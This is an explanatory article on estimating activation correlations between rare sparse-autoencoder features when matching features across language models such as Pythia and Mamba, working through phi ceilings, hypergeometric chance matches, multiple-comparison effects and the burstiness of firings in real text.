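# Estimating correlations between rare sparse-autoencoder features from a finite sample of tokens

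## What is measured when features of two models are matched by correlation?

To match features by correlation, interpretability researchers run two language models on the same text, record how strongly each feature activates at every token, and pair the features whose activations rise and fall together. They use the pairs as evidence about universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn similar internal representations. If the hypothesis holds, much of what researchers learn about one model should apply to others. However, many features activate so rarely that their correlations are estimated from only a handful of activations.

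### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Studying these numbers one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

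A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover such directions. It rewrites the model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each entry of the set is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. Write h for the model's internal activations at one token. The SAE first computes an activation for every feature i,

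fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ),

and then rebuilds h from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant d₀:

h ≈ d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions and the constants to make the rebuilt h close to the original, with a penalty on the sum of the feature activations that drives most of them to exactly zero. Some newer SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero.

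The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features, one of which fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. No single neuron in the model responds to Arabic script in the same way.

### Why researchers compare activations and not weights

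Features of two models can't be matched by looking for the same direction in both. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Each SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 17 of one dictionary has no special relation to feature 17 of another. Each model also develops its own basis for its activations, so the same concept can lie along quite different directions. Sometimes the activation vectors even differ in length. Pythia-70M, a small open model in their comparison, has 512 numbers per token, while the larger Pythia-160M has 768.

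Bricken and colleagues treat a feature as a function that assigns a value to each token, and call two features similar if they assign similar values over a large and diverse set of tokens. The tokens must be the same for both models, so Lan and colleagues compare only models that share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Features whose activations are highly correlated can still have different effects on what the model predicts next. Bricken and colleagues compared activations and effects in one-layer models, where a feature's effect on each possible next token is easy to approximate. Their Arabic feature had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in a second model, but the correlation between the two features' effects was only 0.23. Two features that fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a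 negative correlation of effects. These differences came mostly from tokens that were implausible in context anyway. When Bricken and colleagues weighted effects by the tokens that actually followed in the text, the resulting similarity agreed well with activation correlation. They concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their setting. In deeper models, a feature's effects cannot be approximated so simply.

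### The correlation and a worked example

Both models run on the same N token positions, which make up the token sample. In a pair of features, one from each model, the first fires on *a* of these tokens and the second on *b*. These numbers are the features' firing counts, and the overlap count K is the number of tokens on which both fire. A feature's firing rate p is the share of tokens on which it fires in the whole distribution of text, and its estimate is the firing count divided by N.

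Let xₜ and yₜ be the activations of the two features on token t, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over the sample, zeros included. The activation correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two lists:

r = (Σ xₜyₜ − N x̄ ȳ) / √[(Σ xₜ² − N x̄²)(Σ yₜ² − N ȳ²)].

It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, up to a constant, and it is close to 0 when the two have no linear relation. Suppose that the sample is a sentence of ten tokens and that the two features respond as follows (the numbers are invented):

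| Token | the | cat | sat | on | the | mat | and | the | dog | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature, x | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second feature, y | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Here N = 10, *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and K = 2. The products xₜyₜ add up to 6 + 4 = 10, and the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the numerator is 10 − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.6. The squares add up to 14 and 8, so the terms under the root are 14 − 10 × 0.6² = 10.4 and 8 − 10 × 0.4² = 6.4. The correlation is 7.6 / √(10.4 × 6.4), or about 0.93.

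Now add 999,990 further tokens on which neither feature fires. The averages shrink almost to nothing, the subtracted terms vanish, and r becomes 10 / √(14 × 8), or about 0.94. A sample of a million tokens has therefore produced nearly the same number as a sample of ten, and the number still depends on three words. This holds for sparse features generally. When both firing rates are low, the correlation is very nearly

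r ≈ Σ xₜyₜ / √(Σ xₜ² · Σ yₜ²),

and only the K tokens on which both features fire contribute anything to the top of the fraction. (If one replaces each activation by "fires" or "does not fire", the same formula yields the phi coefficient, which depends on the counts alone.) The size of N says little about how well the sample supports a particular correlation. The firing counts say much more.

The correlation is undefined for a feature that never fires in the sample. All its activations are zero, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both zero. A researcher has to drop the feature or assign it a value by convention, and the choice affects any average over the dictionary.

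To match whole dictionaries, researchers compute r between each feature in one model and every candidate in the other, and take the candidate with the highest r as the feature's best match. If the feature and at least one candidate fire, this procedure always returns a match, even if the other model has learned nothing equivalent. Lan and colleagues found that several features of one model can share the same best match in the other. They also discarded pairs whose strongest activations fell on padding, spaces or punctuation, and pairs whose five top tokens had no keyword in common, because they suspected that these were bad matches.

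### Two experiments that set the practice

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different random seeds and fitted an SAE with 4,096 features to each. They then matched each feature of the first model to the most correlated feature of the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. They report a sample size of 40,960,000 tokens for the Arabic feature's match. They suggested that where features had low correlations, the SAEs may have divided the same material differently, or the models may have learned different things.

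That experiment varied only the seed. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models of different architecture, comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention mechanism. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the most correlated feature across all of Mamba's layers. The mean correlation of these best matches was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95.

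Matching Pythia against a second Pythia model trained with another random seed gave a mean correlation of 0.76. Matching two sets of SAEs, trained with different seeds on the same Pythia model, gave 0.81. Since the result is well below 1 even when the language model is the same, the 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba is best compared with 0.76 or 0.81. By that comparison, changing the architecture lowers the correlation very little. For 90% of the Pythia features, the best correlation in Mamba was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than the best correlation in the second Pythia model.

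The conference version of the study, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), uses a different text collection, SlimPajama, for the main experiment. It reports lower main figures of 0.681, 0.725 and 0.806, with more than 25% of features above 0.95, and keeps the older figures in an appendix among several variations.

| Setting in Wang and colleagues | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to another Pythia | Same Pythia, other SAE seed |
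|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (OpenWebText) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama, main experiment of 2025 | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Program code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Sparsity penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| SAEs that keep a fixed number of activations | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

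The three comparisons rank in the same order in every row, which supports the main finding. The means themselves are less stable, and some of the changes are hard to interpret. For example, doubling the sparsity penalty raises all three means. A stronger penalty may produce cleaner features that correspond better, but it also tends to make features fire on fewer tokens, and a correlation estimated from fewer tokens can more easily come out high. The means do not separate these explanations because they weight every feature equally, however rarely it fires.

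The mean also depends on the direction of matching. It was 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba and 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to Mamba's larger share of simple, low-level features. For Pythia and a third architecture, RWKV, the two directions gave 0.61 and 0.49.

Taking the maximum over many candidates inflates the result, so in the conference version Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features against a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the Mamba SAE. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the mean would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. The observed mean of 0.681 is far higher, so chance cannot account for it. The baseline is weaker evidence about any single pair, because the random mean could be low even if a minority of rare features reached very high values by chance.

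Wang and colleagues also inspected matched pairs by hand. Pairs with a correlation close to 1 were mostly very simple features that fire on one token, such as a prefix, a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. Features with a broader theme tended to have best matches between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both features fired on the same kind of passage but differed in which examples they responded to most strongly. Below about 0.2, the features mostly made no sense to a reader. GPT-4o rated each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples, and the ratings showed the same tendency. Wang and colleagues concluded that a higher correlation does not necessarily mean that two features are closer in meaning. This seems right, because both models receive the same token at the same position, so two features that only detect that token will agree almost perfectly. The highest correlations therefore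 include the easiest cases of agreement, and accidental matches between rare features would also appear there.

### How rarely features fire

The problem is serious because most features are rare. Bricken and colleagues report that features typically fire on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 tokens. Even the PLOS ONE feature, whose subject is very narrow, is fairly frequent by this standard, at 0.02% of tokens (1 in 5,000). In one dictionary they describe in detail, a large group of features fired on around 1 in 100,000 tokens, and they found almost all features in such groups interpretable. A separate cluster near 1 in 10,000,000 was almost entirely uninterpretable, and they suspected it was an artefact of SAE training. As they enlarged the dictionaries, they kept finding rarer features.

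The same shift appears in larger models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, in two widths of roughly 32,000 and 128,000 features. The wider dictionaries had lower firing rates, as He, Shu and colleagues expected, because about 50 features fire on each token at either width. Dividing 50 by the width gives an average firing rate of about 1 in 650 tokens for the narrow dictionaries and 1 in 2,600 for the wide ones. The typical feature probably fires less often than the average, since a few very frequent features account for a disproportionate share of the 50.

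As a rule of thumb, he and colleagues also consider training satisfactory if about 10% of the features do not fire once in 100,000 tokens, though they allow that the share may be higher for larger SAEs. The 10% is not a measured average, and it includes features that failed to train as well as very rare ones. Even in a well-trained SAE, then, a sample of 100,000 tokens can leave one feature in ten without a defined correlation.

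A feature's expected firing count is the sample size N times its firing rate p. In a million tokens, a feature with a rate of 1 in 1,000 fires about 1,000 times, which is enough for most purposes. A feature with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 fires once on average, and if firings were independent, it would be absent from the sample 37% of the time. The 41 million tokens that Bricken and colleagues used for the Arabic feature would contain about 41 firings of such a feature. Wang and colleagues used only a million tokens, but had almost 590,000 candidates for each best match, 144 times the earlier 4,096. A feature with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which may well be meaningful, would fire about ten times in their sample, and the choice among all those candidates would depend on where those ten firings happened to fall.

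## How can two unrelated rare features correlate almost perfectly?

Suppose two unrelated features each fire on one randomly chosen token of the sample. They will usually fire on different tokens, which makes their correlation almost exactly zero. If they happen to fire on the same token, their correlation is 1, the same as for two copies of one feature. Such a match is very unlikely for any particular pair, but much more likely to turn up when a researcher searches hundreds of thousands of candidates for the highest correlation.

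Real text has topics and repeated passages, so firings do not fall on tokens independently, and false matches are more common than they would be if firings were placed at random. Random placement is still a useful starting point because it allows exact calculations.

### The phi coefficient and its ceiling

Replace each activation by 1 if the feature fires on the token and by 0 if it does not. Four counts then describe the whole sample:

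| | Second feature fires | Second feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature fires | K | a − K | a |
| First feature silent | b − K | N − a − b + K | N − a |
| Total | b | N − b | N |

With only zeros and ones, the sum of the products xₜyₜ is K, the sums of squares are a and b, and the averages are a/N and b/N. Putting these into the Pearson formula yields the phi coefficient:

φ = (K − ab/N) / √[a(1 − a/N) · b(1 − b/N)].

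The term ab/N is the overlap that one would expect from random placement, since each of the second feature's b firings has a probability of a/N of landing on a token where the first feature fires. For rare features, this term is far below 1 and the factors 1 − a/N and 1 − b/N are almost exactly 1. What remains is

φ ≈ K / √(ab).

If two features each fire on ten tokens in a million, and four of those tokens are the same, the approximation gives a correlation of 0.4, which is within 0.00001 of the exact value.

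The overlap K cannot exceed the smaller of the two firing counts. If a is the smaller count and b the larger, the highest possible phi coefficient is therefore about a/√(ab), or √(a/b). A feature that fires 100 times and one that fires 1,000 times cannot have a phi coefficient above 0.32, even if the second fires on every token where the first does. Genuine matches can have low correlations for this reason. One model may have a single broad feature where the other has several narrow ones, and each narrow feature will have a low correlation with the broad one.

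Two features can correlate almost perfectly only if they are about equally rare. A phi coefficient above 0.95 requires the rarer feature to fire more than 90% as often as the other. If the rarer feature fires fewer than ten times in the sample, both features must fire on exactly the same tokens.

The ceiling is strict only for the phi coefficient, and the activation correlation can exceed it. In the earlier example about the cat, the mat and the dog, one feature fired on three tokens and the other on two. When a million tokens surround that sentence, the features' phi coefficient is 0.82, which is the ceiling √(2/3), but their activation correlation is 0.94. The phi coefficient counts the unmatched firing on "mat" as heavily as each of the two matched firings. The activation correlation gives it little weight because the activation there was low.

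### How often random firings coincide

Hold the first feature's *a* tokens fixed and place the second feature's *b* firings at random on different tokens of the sample. The overlap count then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many winning tickets one draws from a box without putting any back:

P(K = k) = C(a, k) · C(N − a, b − k) / C(N, b).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The formula counts the placements that put k firings on the first feature's tokens and the other b − k elsewhere, then divides by the total number of placements. For rare features, the distribution is approximately Poisson with mean ab/N, the standard model for counts of rare events.

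For two features that fire ten times each in a million tokens, the mean overlap is 0.0001. The possible outcomes are as follows:

| Overlap count K | Probability | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | −0.00001 |
| 1 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | about 1 in 250 million | 0.2 |

The sample correlation between two unrelated rare features is almost always very slightly negative, but in rare cases it is positive and much larger. These cases balance out to an average of zero. The correlation cannot fall between −0.00001 and 0.1, because the number of tokens on which both features fire must be a whole number.

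The Poisson approximation is accurate for the probability of one shared token but overestimates the probability that all or nearly all firings coincide. If two features fire three times each, the probability that all three firings coincide is 6/N³, and the Poisson formula gives about twenty times that. The calculations below therefore use the hypergeometric distribution.

### Why the usual standard error misleads

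People often judge a correlation by comparing it with its standard error, the typical size of the correlations that chance alone produces. For unrelated variables and a sample of N tokens, the standard error is about 1/√N, or 0.001 for a million tokens. By this standard, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero and already looks unlikely to be chance, and a correlation of 1 looks impossible to get by chance.

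The standard error is correct, even for the rarest features. Pitman, in *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, describes the test behind it, which he had published in 1937. The test takes n pairs of observations, keeps the x values in place, and computes r for every possible ordering of the y values. If the two variables are independent, all n! pairings are equally probable. Pitman's example has five pairs and so 120 pairings. The observed correlation, about −0.87, is the sixth largest in absolute value, so under independence the probability of a correlation at least this strong is 6/120, or 5%. Placing a feature's firings at random is the same procedure applied to a list of mostly zeros.

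Over all pairings, the mean of r is 0 and its variance is exactly 1/(n − 1). To see why, write uₜ and vₜ for the deviations of the x and y values from their averages, and U and V for the sums of their squares. A reshuffling multiplies each uₜ by a randomly chosen v and adds up the products. Call this sum S, so that r = S/√(UV). The average of S² has two parts:

- The squared terms contribute U · V/N, because the average of v² is V/N.
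- The cross terms multiply two different u values by two different v values. The v values add up to zero, so the product of two different ones averages −V/[N(N − 1)]. For the same reason, the products of different u values add up to −U. Together they contribute UV/[N(N − 1)].

The total is UV/(N − 1), and dividing by UV leaves 1/(N − 1).

The derivation uses only the fact that deviations from an average add up to zero, so it holds for two features that fire once each as well as for bell-shaped data. *Derivation of Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation* (Jaffrey and Dushkoff, 2020) also works out the averages of r³, r⁴ and r⁵ and checks its formulas against full enumeration for samples of three to eight points. The average of r², and therefore the spread of r, depends only on the sample size, but the higher averages also depend on the data's distribution. The paper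 concludes that a reshuffling test cannot be distribution-free, meaning that the probability of an extreme r depends on the data as well as the sample size.

The case a = b = 1 shows how far apart the two can be. The features coincide with probability 1/N, and r is then 1. Otherwise r is −1/(N − 1). The mean is

(1/N) · 1 − ((N − 1)/N) · 1/(N − 1) = 0,

and the variance is

(1/N) · 1² + ((N − 1)/N) · 1/(N − 1)² = 1/(N − 1),

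as the general result requires. For a million tokens, the standard deviation is 0.001, so a perfect match lies 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such an event would be a decimal point followed by more than 217,000 zeros. Here it happens once in a million pairs, and practically all of the variance comes from that single outcome.

The probability of a perfect correlation here is almost as high as the variance of r allows. By Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of a distribution, the probability that r lies at least a distance c from zero is at most the variance divided by c². For c = 1 and a million tokens, this upper bound is 1 in 999,999, and the actual probability is 1 in 1,000,000.

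#### When the normal approximation works

Pitman gives two conditions under which the familiar approximation for the distribution of r is good. The skewness of x times the skewness of y, divided by √n, must be small, and the excess kurtosis of x times that of y, divided by n, must also be small. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate it.

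For a feature that fires *a* times with equal strength, the skewness is about √(N/a) and the excess kurtosis is about N/a. Pitman's two quantities then come to about √(N/ab) and N/ab. These are also the skewness and excess kurtosis of a Poisson distribution with mean ab/N. The approximation therefore works only if the expected overlap of two unrelated features is large:

| Firings of each feature in a million tokens | Expected overlap, ab/N | Skewness quantity | Kurtosis quantity |
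|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Only the last row meets the conditions, and its features fire on 1 token in 100. Bricken and colleagues reported that features typically fire on 1 token in 1,000 or fewer, so the approximation is poor for most pairs. This inaccuracy does little harm to matching when features have 1,000 firings. Among several hundred thousand unrelated candidates, the one with the most overlap would share eight or nine tokens with such a feature. That overlap is many standard deviations above the mean, but the correlation is still below 0.01.

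A million observations can be too few for large-sample theory when features are rare. Pitman thought it could be shown that √(n − 1) · r approaches a standard normal distribution whenever both variables have finite variances. *Randomization Inference* (2024) also states a normal limit for the reshuffled correlation, and *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) attributes such a result to DiCiccio and Romano for data with finite fourth moments. Feature activations meet these conditions because they are bounded in practice. But the limit applies when the sample keeps growing and the distribution stays the same. If two unrelated features each fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens, their expected overlap reaches 1 only at 10 billion tokens, and it would have to be much larger than 1 for the normal curve to fit.

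DiCiccio and Romano also proposed a corrected statistic for variables that are uncorrelated but still dependent, for which the ordinary reshuffling test can reject too often. It divides √n · r by τ̂, an estimate of the actual spread of √n · r. The square of τ̂ is the average of (x − x̄)²(y − ȳ)² divided by the product of the two variances. For rare features that fire with equal strength, τ̂² is about KN/(ab), so the corrected statistic is about √K.

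Two features that each fire once, on the same token, score 1,000 without the correction and 1 with it. Under a normal curve, a score of 1 has a probability of about 16%, which is far too high, since the exact probability is 1 in a million. The correction avoids the absurdly small probability implied by a score of 1,000, but it still relies on a large-sample normal approximation, which does not apply to a single shared token. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability directly from a, b, K and N.

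### A search among 589,824 candidates

One chance in a million is small for a pair chosen in advance, but a best match is selected from many candidates, so the probability has to be multiplied by the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared Pythia with Mamba on a sample of 1 million tokens, with 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 Mamba features as candidates for each Pythia feature.

The table below applies the hypergeometric distribution to these sizes. Wang and colleagues do not report these figures. The calculation assumes that every candidate is unrelated to the Pythia feature, fires at random and fires the same number of times.

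| Firings of each feature | Phi with one shared token | Expected number of such candidates | Phi with two shared tokens | Expected number of such candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 59 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5,800 | 0.02 | 29 |

For a feature that fires once, the expected number of perfect chance matches is 589,824/1,000,000, or about 0.59, and the probability of at least one is 45%. For a feature that fires twice, a perfect chance match is extremely unlikely, but a chance correlation of 0.5 is very likely (91%). With three firings, the highest chance correlation is nearly always 0.33, and one of 0.67 or higher would occur in about 1 search in 100,000. With ten firings, the highest chance correlation rarely exceeds 0.1.

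The danger disappears so quickly because the first shared token is easy to find among so many candidates, while each further one costs another factor of roughly a million. As the firing count rises, one shared token is also worth less. Two features that share exactly one token have a phi coefficient of 1/√(ab), and this happens with a probability of about ab/N. The expected number of candidates that reach a given value φ through a single shared token is therefore about

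(number of candidates / N) / φ².

With 0.59 candidates per token, this gives 0.59 for φ = 1 and 2.4 for φ = 0.5, as in the table. If all candidates were equally rare, a search with more candidates than tokens would find, on average, more than one perfect match for every feature that fires once.

A Pythia feature that fires once in the sample can reach a correlation of 1 only with a Mamba feature that also fires once, on the same token. If there is no such feature, the best match will usually be the rarest Mamba feature that fires on that token. Whatever the two features mean, their phi coefficient is 0.5 if the Mamba feature fires four times in the sample and 0.2 if it fires 25 times.

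The number of perfect chance matches in a study depends on how many features fire exactly once. Pythia has 12 × 24,576 = 294,912 features in this comparison. If 5% of the features in both models fired once, about 430 Pythia features, or 0.15% of the total, would have a perfect match by chance. If 10% fired once, about 1,700 would, roughly four times as many, because doubling the share doubles both the number of Pythia features that fire once and the number of features in the other model that can match them.

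A feature whose firings are independent from token to token fires exactly once with probability about Np · e^(−Np), which is never more than 37%, whatever its firing rate p. Even if every feature of both models had the least favourable rate, 1 in a million, only about 7% of the Pythia features would have a perfect match by chance. Wang and colleagues found matches with correlations above 0.95 for more than 30% of them. Random coincidences between features that fire with similar strength each time therefore cannot explain most of those matches, and under realistic firing rates they would explain very few.

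### When one firing is much stronger than the others

The table counts every firing equally, but the activation correlation weights firings by strength, so a feature with several firings can behave as if it had only one.

Suppose one feature fires on three tokens with activations 9, 1 and 1, and another fires on three tokens with activations 10, 1 and 1. If they share only the token on which both are strongest, their phi coefficient is 0.33, but their activation correlation is 90/√(83 × 102), or about 0.98. The probability that the two strongest tokens coincide is again 1/N. A search among 589,824 candidates with this pattern would produce an average of 0.59 matches at about 0.98, compared with 0.00001 matches at 0.67 in the table.

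Pitman uses a quantity that measures this kind of dominance, though in a different test, one for paired differences. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the values divided by the square of the sum of their squares. It is close to 1 if one value is much larger than all the others, and close to 1/m if m values of similar size dominate. Its inverse can serve as an effective number of firings:

(Σ xₜ²)² / Σ xₜ⁴.

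The effective number is 1.05 for activations of 9, 1 and 1, and 3 for three equal activations. A feature's correlation can therefore rest on less evidence than its firing count suggests.

Chebyshev's inequality also sets a limit here, because it applies to any pattern of activations. The expected number of unrelated candidates with a correlation of at least 0.95 is at most 589,824/(999,999 × 0.95²), or about 0.65 per feature. A feature can come near that limit only if it depends almost entirely on one token. For two features with 100 firings each to reach 0.95 through one shared token, both would have to activate more than 40 times as strongly on that token as on any other. This seems unlikely for most features. Chance alone is therefore a concern almost exclusively for features that fire on only a few tokens or have a few activations much stronger than the rest.

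### What a study would have to report

A correlation of 0.97 can come from one shared token or from ten thousand, so readers need the firing counts of the matched pairs to see how many matches could be due to chance.

The most informative figures are a, b and K for each pair, or at least a table showing how many pairs in each range of correlation share one token, two tokens, three to nine, and so on. With these, a reader can repeat the calculation above using the actual mixture of rare and frequent candidates. For pairs with correlations close to 1, one count is nearly enough if the activations are similar in strength, because the ceiling forces a, b and K to be almost equal. If the activations are very unequal, the effective number of firings is more useful.

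Without such counts, the evidence is only indirect. Most of the pairs with correlations close to 1 that Wang and colleagues inspected were single-token features. Many of those tokens are common in ordinary text, so those features probably fired often enough to rule out a random coincidence. But Wang and colleagues could inspect only a small part of the 294,912 best matches by hand, and a single-token feature can also respond to an unusual word.

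The counts would also help a researcher check whether random placement is an adequate model. If two unrelated features fire twice each in a sample of N tokens, the probability that both firings coincide is about 2/N², or 1 in 500 billion for a million tokens. The comparison between Pythia and Mamba involves about 174 billion pairs of features. Even if every feature in both models fired exactly twice, the expected number of perfect matches by chance would be only 0.35. If a researcher found hundreds of perfect matches with two shared tokens each, random placement could not explain them. Either the features would really correspond, or something in the text would have made them fire on the same tokens.

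## Why does real text produce more false matches than random placement would?

Random placement assumes that each firing is independent and can land on any token in the sample. Real text breaks this assumption in several ways. A feature that fires once in a document is likely to fire there again. Two related features can look identical because the sample contains no text on which they differ. A single odd token can set off a large share of a dictionary's rare features. Each of these can produce correlations near 1 that would almost never occur under random placement.

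### Bursts and independent occurrences

A sample might contain 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One feature responds to legal contracts and fires on every token of the only contract in the sample. An unrelated feature in the other model responds to scanning errors and fires on every token of the only badly scanned document. The contract has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also being the badly scanned document. If it is, the two features fire on exactly the same 1,000 tokens, so their phi coefficient is 1. Their activation correlation is also 1 if each fires with constant strength.

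If the same firings were scattered over the sample at random, the probability of complete overlap would be less than 10^-3400. The average overlap, ab/N, is one token whether the firings are scattered or come in bursts. Scattered firings nearly always share between zero and five tokens, while the bursts share all 1,000 tokens in one pair out of 1,000 and none in the other pairs.

The correlation therefore behaves as it would for two features that each fire once in a sample of only 1,000 tokens. Its standard deviation is 1/√999, or about 0.032, more than thirty times the 0.001 expected from a million tokens. The reliability of the correlation depends on the number of independent occurrences, meaning separate pieces of text that set off the feature. Each feature here has only one, so its high firing count does not make a chance match less likely.

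Constant strength is a simplification. If the activations vary independently within the document, and each feature's activations have a standard deviation of half their mean, the activation correlation is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, which is still high for two unrelated features.

Bursts also make a search through many candidates more likely to return a false match. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for 589,824 candidates, the number in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba. The calculation is for the worst case, in which every candidate is unrelated to the feature being matched and fires throughout the same number of randomly chosen documents.

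| Documents per feature | Firings per feature | Expected perfect matches | Expected candidates sharing all documents but one | Phi of those candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 590 | – | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.2 | 2,400 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.004 | 11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.00000007 | 0.0004 | 0.8 |

Even if only one candidate in 1,000 fired throughout a single document and the rest never overlapped with it, the expected number of perfect matches would be 0.59, the same as for features that fire only once under random placement. A second or third occurrence also rules out fewer false matches than it would if firings were placed at random. If each feature had three scattered firings, a search would find on average 0.00001 candidates with a phi coefficient of 0.67, but if each fired throughout three documents, it would find 11.

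Counting documents is not always enough, because text repeats. Suppose 50 web pages contain the same software licence, and one feature responds to words in capitals while another responds to disclaimers of liability. In this sample, both might fire only on the licence's capitalised disclaimer, which gives them 50 shared firings in 50 documents. But identical passages with identical preceding text produce identical activations, so if the text before the licence is also the same on every page, the 50 firings are copies of one observation.

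### How strongly words and features cluster

Corpus linguists, who study language through large text collections, call the clustering of words burstiness, a term that goes back to work by Church and Gale. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) explains that once a rare word has occurred in a document, it is likely to occur there more often than a Poisson distribution with the word's average frequency would predict. *Know thy corpus!* (2020) describes Church's related finding that a word was much more likely to appear in one part of a text if it had already appeared in another.

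Two words can be about equally frequent but differ greatly in burstiness. *A statistical significance testing approach for measuring term burstiness* (2023) compares "boycott", which is concentrated in a modest number of articles about consumer activism, with "somewhat", which is spread over the whole collection. In a collection of medical documents described in *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017), "also" occurs 216 times in 180 documents, or 1.2 times per document. The word "dna" has nearly the same total count but a much higher estimated burstiness.

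These results matter for feature matching because most of the pairs with correlations near 1 that Wang and colleagues inspected were single-token features. A feature that detects one word fires in bursts when the word appears in bursts. The 2023 significance test measures how far a word departs from random placement, using only its total count and the number of documents that contain it. Researchers could record the same two numbers for every feature.

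Rare words seem to be spread especially unevenly. In the Russian texts, the rarer a word was, the more its frequency varied between texts relative to its average. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) measures the distances between successive occurrences of a word. The Spanish function words "y" and "la" were spaced almost randomly, while very infrequent words could have high burstiness scores. The paper recommends a minimum count when selecting words by this score, since a very rare word may belong to an irrelevant part of the text. The same difficulty would arise with rare features, which may well come in bursts but fire too seldom for each one's burstiness to be measured reliably.

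Direct measurements on SAE features exist, but they cover mainly frequent ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, counted how many consecutive tokens a feature stays active. They used the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The average run was 1.1 tokens at the first layer and rose to 1.8 deeper in the model. They then compared these runs with two kinds of shuffled text:

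- Shuffling tokens across the whole collection gave the run length expected from independent firings, 1/(1 − p) for a feature with firing rate p. At the average rates of these features, 3% to 7%, that is about 1.03 to 1.08 tokens.
- Shuffling tokens only within each text gave runs of 1.1 to 1.3 tokens. This preserves how often each feature fires in each text but destroys the order.

The gap between the two shuffles suggests that firings concentrate in particular texts. The further increase to 1.8 in the real order comes from clustering within a text. Both effects are modest compared with the effect of a feature that fires on 1,000 tokens in a row, but run length doesn't measure all of the clustering. A feature that fires on every mention of a character's name may have runs of one token and still fire hundreds of times in a single novel.

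*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activations still pointed along a feature's direction up to 512 tokens after the feature fired. In natural documents, the signal was still clearly above its usual level at 512 tokens. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero well before that. This shows that a document's wider context keeps affecting activations along the feature's direction, though the feature does not necessarily fire again.

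*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more visual demonstration, using four unrelated texts joined together, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*. The most active features mostly switched on and off at the joins, although some continued into the next text. These SAEs were trained to produce features that change smoothly from token to token, so the result may overstate the effect in ordinary SAEs. The usual training objective has the opposite bias. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), it implicitly assumes that features are independent over time, much as random placement does.

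This evidence doesn't settle how bursty rare features are. Cagnetta and Acevedo left out rarer features because those features had too few runs for a stable average, and Luo and colleagues required at least 256 activations. No one appears to have published how many documents a typical rare feature fires in.

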